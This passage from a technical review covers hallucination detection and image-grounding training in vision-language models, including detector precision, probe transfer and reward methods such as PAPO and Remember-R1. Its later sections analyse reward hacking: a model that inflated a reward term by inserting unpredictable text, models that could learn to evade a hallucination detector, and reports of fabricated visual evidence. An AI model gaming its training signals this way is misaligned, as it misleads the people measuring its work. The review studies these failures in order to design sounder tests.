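Hallucination rates in the COCO test ranged from 15 to 26%. At a rate of 20%, 1,000 object mentions would include 200 hallucinated objects and 800 real ones. A detector that catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 25% of real objects would flag 160 of the hallucinated objects and 200 of the real ones, so only 44% of its flags would be correct. If the false flags are independent, a caption that correctly names ten objects would have only a 6% chance of having none flagged.

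That detector is better than the ones in the table. If the scores of real and hallucinated words followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.813 that caught 80% of the hallucinations would also flag 34% of the real objects, and 37% of its flags would be correct. For 80% of its flags to be correct while it still caught 80% of the hallucinations, it could flag only 5% of the real objects, which would require an AUROC of about 0.96. Today's scores are therefore more useful for choosing among several captions, or for deciding which ones a person should check, than for deleting words automatically.

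### New photographs and new models

Chen and colleagues repeated their main tests on Objects365, a second photograph collection, where the average hallucination rate was 39%. Position's average AUROC fell from 0.797 to 0.660, while GLSim scored 0.714 and SVAR 0.701. In Qwen3-VL-8B, position was close to chance (0.568), but SVAR still reached 0.715. This is probably the best evidence that an attention score can carry information beyond position. But it doesn't show that a detector tuned on one collection works on another, because the researchers chose new settings for Objects365. For Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, SVAR used layers 2 to 21 on COCO and 10 to 35 on Objects365.

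In *HalluWord*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hallucination probe trained on one model works on others. They collected 9,000 answers from six open models to the same 1,500 questions and labelled the individual words. They trained a probe on the internal states of LLaVA-1.5-7B. To use it on another model, they had LLaVA read that model's answers and fitted a linear map from the other model's states to LLaVA's. Fitting this map requires no hallucination labels. The table compares the transferred probe with a similar probe trained on each model's own labelled answers.

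| Model | Hallucinated words (%) | F1, own probe | F1, transferred probe | AUROC, transferred probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 10.0 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| InternVL2-4B | 8.0 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 6.7 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 6.4 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

The transferred probe ranks words about equally well in all four models, but its F1 varies a lot. A likely reason is that the researchers set the alarm threshold on LLaVA, which hallucinated 15.6% of its words, and reused it on models that hallucinate about half as often. *Grounding Probes* (2026) found a similar problem in text-only models. Its probes still scored between 0.837 and 0.943 on question answering from another dataset, but their default threshold was further off there. A detector's threshold should therefore be rechecked on each new model and task, even if its ranking carries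 over.

HalluWord also compares internal probes with a second model that looks at the image again. On average over five models, the best probes reached an F1 of 0.58 and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.71. GPT-6.1 Sol helped label the data, which favours it, but Gemini 3.8 Flash did not help and still reached 0.69. Detectors using output probabilities alone did not exceed 0.26.

### How far can text alone go?

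In the SHROOM-Visions competition, two teams, USP and L1cache, entered classifiers that read only text. In English, these reached correlations of 0.35 and 0.37 with the annotators' marks, according to Vázquez and colleagues. The best system reached 0.55, and a baseline that marks nothing got 0.16, because about 16% of the answers contain no marked error. In Chinese, the text-only systems scored 0.42 and 0.41, compared with 0.61 for the best system and 0.26 for the baseline. In both languages, the text-only systems achieved roughly half of the best system's improvement over the baseline.

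A detector can legitimately catch some errors from the text alone, since an answer can contradict itself or make a claim that is unlikely for any photograph. So a good score on this test doesn't show that the detector compares the text with the image.

None of the competition's human-written errors were in the training data, but teams ranked in much the same order on them as on randomly sampled model answers (in English, the rank correlation was 0.80). The order at the top is uncertain, since the leading team's position ranged from first to tenth when the organisers resampled the English test set.

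The format of the training data also affects which shortcuts a probe can learn. Zhang and colleagues trained VIB-Probe on one part of POPE and report good transfer to other benchmarks, including descriptions. This is a useful test because a probe trained on one-word answers can't have learned to flag words just for coming late in a description, though it could still have learned to flag "yes" answers.

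### Medical images

Answer length is a similar shortcut in medicine. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, on three kinds of question about 856 chest X-rays. It counted omitted findings as hallucinations, which is broader than the usual definition. Length alone predicted which answers contained an error, with an AUROC of 0.78 overall and 0.91 for InternVL2.

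Much of this comes from the mix of questions. Requests for a diagnosis produced long answers, and 97 to 99% of these contained an error in the five models that generate text. Yes-or-no questions produced short answers, with error rates of 21 to 65%. Within one kind of question, length predicted errors less well, with an AUROC of 0.79 for diagnoses, 0.65 for open descriptions and 0.45 for yes-or-no questions. A longer answer also has more room for a mistake, so length can predict that an answer contains an error without helping to find it. The HALP probes, which Kogilathota and colleagues trained on six pooled benchmarks, may rely on a similar shortcut.

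Detectors based on output probabilities transfer poorly to medical text. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested four of them on X-ray reports and medical questions, using four models, and AUROC ranged from 0.41 to 0.68. The paper's method, CLEAR, finds the part of the image that a phrase refers to, blurs it and has the model answer again. It then checks whether the phrase still appears in the new answer and whether the image still matches it. CLEAR scored 0.68 to 0.80 and beat the best rival in 14 of 16 comparisons. It doesn't need the model's internal states, so it could also work on closed models, but the model has to generate at least one extra answer per phrase.

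The AUPRC figures in this study look much better, at up to 0.95, but mostly because hallucinated phrases were common. On one set of reports, a score with an AUROC of 0.41, worse than guessing, still had an AUPRC of 0.72.

Zou and colleagues also tested for shortcuts in wording. They took 100 phrases that the image supports and changed one clinical detail in each, such as left to right or mild to severe. Both versions have nearly the same length and vocabulary, so little besides the image can help a detector tell them apart. CLEAR reached an AUROC of 0.80 on phrases from reports and 0.82 on answers to questions. Some edits add or remove a negation, which CLEAR uses as one of its inputs, so wording may still have helped a little.

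### Checks for a credible detector

Chen and colleagues recommend comparing every new detector with word position and measuring how much it depends on the image. The other checks below follow from the failures described above.

| Check | Problem it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Compare the detector with word position, answer length and a classifier that reads only the text | The score needs no image |
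| Keep the text and change the image behind it | The score ignores this particular image |
| Have the model name objects in a different order | The score depends on position |
| Leave a whole benchmark or type of question out of training | The detector recognises where a question came from |
| Use pairs of phrases that differ in one detail | The detector relies on wording |
| Report language-based and image-sensitive hallucinations separately | The detector misses one kind |
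| Fix the threshold in advance and report precision at the expected hallucination rate | Most alarms are false |

Using position is reasonable, since later words in ordinary captions are more likely to be hallucinated. HaloProbe does so explicitly, in a separate classifier. If a new prompt changed where hallucinations occur, that classifier would give the wrong odds, but one could retrain it with little effort and perhaps keep the part that uses the internal signals. SVAR and PAS each combine position and internal signals in a single number, so the two are harder to separate.

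## Can these signals be used to train a model to rely on the image?

Training on signals such as attention to the image usually improves accuracy by one to four points over the same training without the signal. It is less clear that the trained models follow the image over the language prior, because the studies of the four methods below did not use conflict images and only one used a hallucination benchmark. All the studies trained open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

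A signal can set the weight of each training example or word, add a loss on the model's internal states, or add to the reward in reinforcement learning. All the extra computation happens during training, so the finished model runs as fast as before.

### Why rewarding correct answers may not be enough

Most of these methods build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model samples a group of answers to the same question, and each answer $i$ gets a reward $R_i$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The answer's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

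$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. An answer of "four" is therefore reinforced equally whether the model counted the dog's legs in the image or relied on the fact that dogs have four legs.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, sorted 200 errors of a small Qwen model trained this way and attributed 67% to misreading the image. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, measured how many of a model's errors disappear when a stronger model describes the image for it. Reinforcement learning helped less on benchmarks where better descriptions fixed more errors. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) offers the explanation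 that a correct final answer depends more closely on good reasoning than on good perception, so rewarding correct answers trains perception only weakly.

### Giving more weight to visual words

*Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* introduces a method (VGPO) that keeps the reward for correct answers but spreads it unevenly over the tokens. It gives the token at step $t$ a visual focus score, based on the similarity between the token's internal state $h_t$ and the average state $\bar{v}$ of the image tokens:

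$$\rho_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(h_t, \bar{v})\big)$$

To counter the decline in attention over long answers, the method raises the scores of the most visual fifth of tokens in the second half of the answer, by up to 30% at the very end. It then adjusts the advantage:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = A_i\,(1 + \psi_{i,t})(1 + \varphi_i)$$

Here $\psi_{i,t}$ measures how far the token's score is above the average for its answer, and $\varphi_i$ measures how far the answer's total score is above the average for its group.

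Because the weights multiply the advantage, a highly visual token in a wrong answer gets a larger penalty. The method therefore focuses learning on the words that seem to depend on the image, without directly rewarding the model for a high score.

The total score also depends heavily on length. A token whose state has no similarity to the image still scores 0.5, so an answer of 400 such tokens scores 200. An answer of 300 tokens, each with a similarity of 0.2, scores only 180, even though every token is more similar to the image. The weight $\varphi_i$ may therefore mostly distinguish long answers from short ones.

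The timing matters too. When the researchers raised scores throughout the answer instead of only in the second half, average accuracy fell to 53.5%, well below the 62.2% for training without visual weights. They also acknowledge that late steps may involve only calculation, and that the method can't recover details the vision encoder missed.

### Training image tokens to name what they show

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, turn the logit lens into a loss. If a photograph contains a cat, the image tokens inside the cat's box should decode to "cat", and the others shouldn't. With $P$ for the tokens inside the box, $Q$ for those outside and $p_s$ for the probability that the lens gives the word at token $s$, the loss is

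$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lens}} = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{s \in P} \log p_s \;-\; \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{s \in Q} \log(1 - p_s)$$

The method adds half of this to the ordinary loss for predicting the next word. It needs annotated boxes during training but no change to the model's architecture.

The trained models' lens maps outline objects much more clearly, and the lens score inside an object's box, relative to the whole image, roughly triples. The loss directly optimizes for this, so it doesn't show that the answers depend more on the image.

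The loss is only indirectly linked to the answers. It applies to the image tokens' states after the last layer, which no later layer uses. In principle, the last layer could learn to name each patch without changing anything that the answer position retrieves. In practice, training also changes earlier layers, and accuracy on POPE improves. But when the researchers applied the loss to layers 13 to 16 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose output later positions can attend to, accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 93.9% for the last layer alone. If the loss worked simply by making patches easier for later positions to use, one would expect higher accuracy from layers 13 to 16.

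### Rewarding attention and visual vocabulary

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember-R1*, add three rewards to the one for a correct answer, all aimed at forgetting in long reasoning:

$$R = r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{words}} + r_{\text{memory}} + r_{\text{region}}$$

A larger model listed visible objects and attributes for each of 38,657 training questions and drew boxes around the relevant regions, and people checked the results. The word reward increases with the number of listed keywords in the answer, and counts a keyword for more if its last mention comes late. With $\mu$ for the average visual attention share in the final layer, over a window at the start or end of the answer, the memory reward is

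$$r_{\text{memory}} = 1 + \mu_{\text{end}} - \mu_{\text{start}}$$

The region reward uses $B_t$, the part of the attention to the image at step $t$ that falls inside the boxes, and gives later steps more weight:

$$r_{\text{region}} = \frac{\sum_t t\, B_t}{\sum_t t}$$

A model can raise all three rewards without relying more on the image. The memory reward is 0.8 if attention to the image falls from 30% to 10%, but 1.0 if it stays at 10% throughout, so the model can raise it by attending less to the image at the start. It can raise the region reward by attending less to the rest of the image, and the word reward by ending every answer with a list of visible objects.

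GRPO can also magnify small differences in these rewards. If all eight answers in a group are correct, the reward for correctness cancels out. Dividing by the standard deviation then turns tiny differences in attention or vocabulary into advantages as large as those between right and wrong answers.

The formulas make these shortcuts possible, but Chen and colleagues don't report that their models used them. They report that attention to the image declined more slowly after training, but the training rewarded that slower decline.

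### Rewarding sensitivity to the image

Perception-aware policy optimisation (PAPO), the method of Wang, Guo and colleagues, rewards a difference in output. For each sampled answer $o$ to a question $q$, it compares the answer's probability given the intact image $I$ with its probability given a copy $I_{\text{mask}}$ that has 60% of its patches blacked out at random. The full objective, which training maximises, is

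$$J = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(o \mid q, I)\,\|\,\pi(o \mid q, I_{\text{mask}})\big] - \eta_1 H[\pi] - \eta_2 H[\pi_{\text{mask}}]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's output distribution and $\pi_{\text{mask}}$ is its output distribution when the image is masked. The divergence term encourages answers that become less likely when most of the image is missing. The entropies $H$ measure how unpredictable the outputs are. Wang and colleagues added the entropy penalties because the divergence term alone could ruin the model.

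The divergence has no upper limit, and a model can raise it without using the image any better. Suppose a correct word has a probability of 0.6 with the intact image and 0.3 with a partly masked one. If training lowers the masked probability to 0.06, the ratio $r$ of the two probabilities rises from 2 to 10. The model has only become worse at using the masked image, which may still show enough to answer the question. The paper's printed estimate of the divergence, $r - \ln r - 1$, rises about 22-fold in this example, so a few words with extreme ratios can dominate the estimate.

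With $\gamma = 0.02$ and no entropy penalties, the 7-billion-parameter model over-optimised the term and began to insert unrelated words and numbers into its reasoning. A judge model rated its answers about 18% less relevant to the question than those of a model trained with GRPO alone, and the divergence varied 8.4 times as much from token to token. The model apparently raised the term by producing unpredictable text. Larger models, a higher $\gamma$ and a completely black comparison image all made collapse more likely. At $\gamma = 0.04$, the average accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter model fell to 34.4%, compared with 47.9% for GRPO.

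Entropy rose with both the intact and the masked image as the collapse began, so the researchers penalised it in both cases. They compared this with other remedies on the 7-billion-parameter model, where GRPO scored 58.8%. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model gave 60.4%, an entropy penalty for the intact image alone gave 61.1%, and both entropy penalties together gave 61.7%. Penalising entropy for the masked image alone only delayed the collapse.

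The penalties discourage one way of inflating the divergence, but don't ensure that the remaining divergence reflects better reading of the image. Benchmark averages can also fail to reveal the problem. One run with weaker entropy penalties collapsed late in training but still scored 59.4%, above GRPO, and had the highest counting score of the runs compared.

### How large are the gains?

The table compares each method with the same kind of training without the signal. Scores are percentages. The averages for Remember-R1 and for VGPO on the 3B and 32B models are calculated from the published results for each benchmark.

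| Method | Model | Without signal | With signal | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGPO | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 52.5 | 56.1 | Task accuracy |
| VGPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.2 | 65.3 | Task accuracy |
| VGPO | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 67.0 | 69.1 | Task accuracy |
| Logit lens loss | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.0 | 92.4 | Object hallucination (POPE) |
| Logit lens loss | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.5 | 93.9 | Object hallucination (POPE) |
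| Logit lens loss, trained on locating objects | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.3 | 87.9 | Object hallucination (POPE) |
| Remember-R1 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.8 | 57.6 | Task accuracy |
| PAPO | Qwen3-VL-2B | 46.8 | 49.3 | Task accuracy |
| PAPO | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.9 | 49.9 | Task accuracy |
| PAPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.8 | 61.7 | Task accuracy |
| PAPO, stronger baseline | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.3 | 63.2 | Task accuracy |

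The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. PAPO's largest overall gain, a relative 17.5%, is over a collapsed run of DAPO, a variant of GRPO. When an entropy penalty delayed that baseline's collapse without fully preventing it, the gain shrank to 0.9 points, as the last row shows. VGPO also uses DAPO as its baseline. Its DAPO run scored 69.6% on the MathVerse benchmark, compared with 55.6% for the collapsed DAPO run in the PAPO study, although both started from the same model and used the same training collection.

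A single benchmark can also account for much of an average gain. When PAPO replaced GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on counting simple objects rose from 73.9% to 89.8%, which accounts for about three fifths of the model's average gain. Counting depends on the image, so the improvement is real, but the average makes it look broader than it is.

All three added rewards contribute to Remember-R1's gain. Removing any one lowered the average by 1.1 to 2.0 points, with the smallest drop from removing the memory reward, which targets forgetting most directly. Chen and colleagues report no 7-billion-parameter model trained with the correctness reward alone, so we can't tell how much the visual rewards contributed at that size.

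For the logit lens loss, the higher POPE scores come from models trained on about 160,000 questions in POPE's format. The transfer result is better evidence, but it is only 1.1 points above the original model's 86.8%, and the training photographs still came from COCO, as POPE's do. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki report accuracy but not how often the models answered "yes", so a change in how often they did could explain part of the gain. On general visual questions, the loss added at most 0.3 points. Its clearest benefit on new photographs is in pointing at objects, where LLaVA-1.5-7B's median error fell from 13.0 to 9.2 pixels on categories it had not trained on.

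Among the task-accuracy studies, Wang and colleagues came closest to measuring hallucination. They counted perception errors by hand and found 30.5% fewer with PAPO than with GRPO. PAPO also correctly answered 41% of 60 questions on which the GRPO model had misread the image, but the GRPO model would probably have corrected some of these on another attempt.

Yang and colleagues found that strengthening the visual signal in two earlier methods, one based on rewards and one on token weights, did not systematically increase the gains on benchmarks with more perceptual errors to fix, where it should help most. Their own method, GRAD, trains attention directly by moving the model's attention in weaker answers closer to its attention in the best answer in the group. They report improvements on seven benchmarks at two model sizes.

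### What changes without a visual reward

Reinforcement learning can increase attention to the image even without a reward for it. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on four tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling into holes, making 12 from number cards, pushing boxes in Sokoban, and finding objects in a simulated home. The rewards covered success, answer format and, in some tasks, invalid moves. At 11 times during training, they also asked the model simple questions about still images, such as how many holes a map contained. Its accuracy on these questions rose by up to about 11 percentage points.

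Probe results improved for the language model but changed little for the vision encoder. On the lake maps, a probe on the encoder's output stayed between 65.6% and 68.9%, while one on layer 17 of the language model rose from 80.6% to 91.7%. In Sokoban, the encoder probe stayed between 20.7% and 23.6%, while the layer 17 probe rose from 47.9% to 63.6%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model learned to use visual information better and its perception hardly changed.

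The second half of that conclusion has weaker support. The language model gets all its information about a picture from the encoder, yet the probe on layer 17 did better than the encoder probe from the start. The encoder's output must therefore have contained information that the encoder probe failed to extract, so the encoder could have improved without raising that probe's score. The researchers acknowledge that the encoder's representations may have changed.

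The attention an image token received rose only slightly, from 0.340 to 0.358 times the average per token. To test whether such a small shift could matter, the researchers added a constant to the attention scores of image tokens, before the softmax, in the second half of the untrained model's layers. Accuracy rose from 28.9% to 33.9% on the lake maps, from 82.2% to 83.3% on the cards, from 25.0% to 27.9% in Sokoban and from 78.8% to 80.5% in the home. On the first three tasks, these gains amount to only nine, two and four more correct answers. But boosting text tokens instead lowered accuracy on the lake maps to 23.3%, so it seems to matter which tokens are boosted.

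This is some of the better evidence that attention contributes to the gains, because it comes from changing attention directly, and the training had not rewarded attention. It doesn't show that the model follows the image when its prior suggests a different answer, since hole counts and card values have no strong expected answer for the image to contradict.

### When the target is also the test

A signal becomes less useful for checking a model once the model has trained on it. This can happen without anything like deception. Suppose a detector catches 80 of the 100 hallucinated objects in a set of captions, and training removes exactly those 80. The detector now finds no hallucinations, although 20 remain.

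*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a separate model to find hallucinated tokens and lowers their advantage during training. The measured hallucination rate fell and then levelled off, which the paper takes as confirmation that the trained model wasn't exploiting the detector. But the same pattern could appear if the model had learned to avoid detection. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a different measure, such as human labels.

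The PAPO collapse is direct evidence that training can over-optimise a vision-language model's sensitivity to masking. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that imperfect rewards can lead models to fabricate visual evidence, and that noisy rewards for evidence keywords can introduce new shortcuts. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also lists gaming visual-grounding metrics as a typical pattern of reward hacking.

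A model might learn to inflate its attention share in a useless way, though this is an inference. It could put the extra weight on attention sinks, whose small value vectors contribute little to the output, and the memory reward in Remember-R1 would count that weight in full. None of the training studies here measured how much of the added attention went to sinks. *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that rewarding attention to the relevant parts of physics diagrams concentrated attention on fewer patches, but it warns that the gain in perception may weaken symbolic reasoning.

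### A test with held-out measures

*On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* recommends checking whether a signal correlates with correct perception before training on it. In its experiments, rewards from a teacher model worked nearly as well as rewards based on the true visual facts, and clearly better than the model's ratings of itself. Training can weaken a signal's correlation with correct perception, so the finished model needs a separate test.

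A convincing test would compare three versions of the same model. One would be trained without the visual signal and one with it. The third would get the same visual rewards, shuffled among the answers in each group, to show whether the information in the signal matters or whether any added variation in the rewards would have the same effect. Each version would need several training runs, since a single run can collapse.

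The held-out detector should use different evidence from the training signal. If training rewarded attention, the detector could be a second model that processes the image again. The researchers would fix the detector's threshold in advance and never use the detector to choose a checkpoint. They would also compare its output with human labels on all three versions, because its accuracy may differ between them.

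The held-out conflict set should contain objects and attributes that were absent from training, each in an ordinary and an altered version. It should include questions about both the object's colour in the picture and its usual colour, so that a model can't do well by always contradicting the prior or always copying the image. Together, the results would help show whether the model reads the image better or whether training only changed the signal.

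| Trained signal | Accuracy on altered pictures | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Stays the same | The model uses the image better |
| Rises | Stays the same | Stays the same | The signal changed without affecting the answers |
| Rises | Rises | Falls | The model has learned to distrust the prior |

If two versions of the model differ in correctness on 10% of the pictures, the set would need about 870 altered pictures to detect a net gain of 3 percentage points with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level. That is more than the 575 recoloured objects in Visual CounterFact, and it doesn't allow for differences between training runs.
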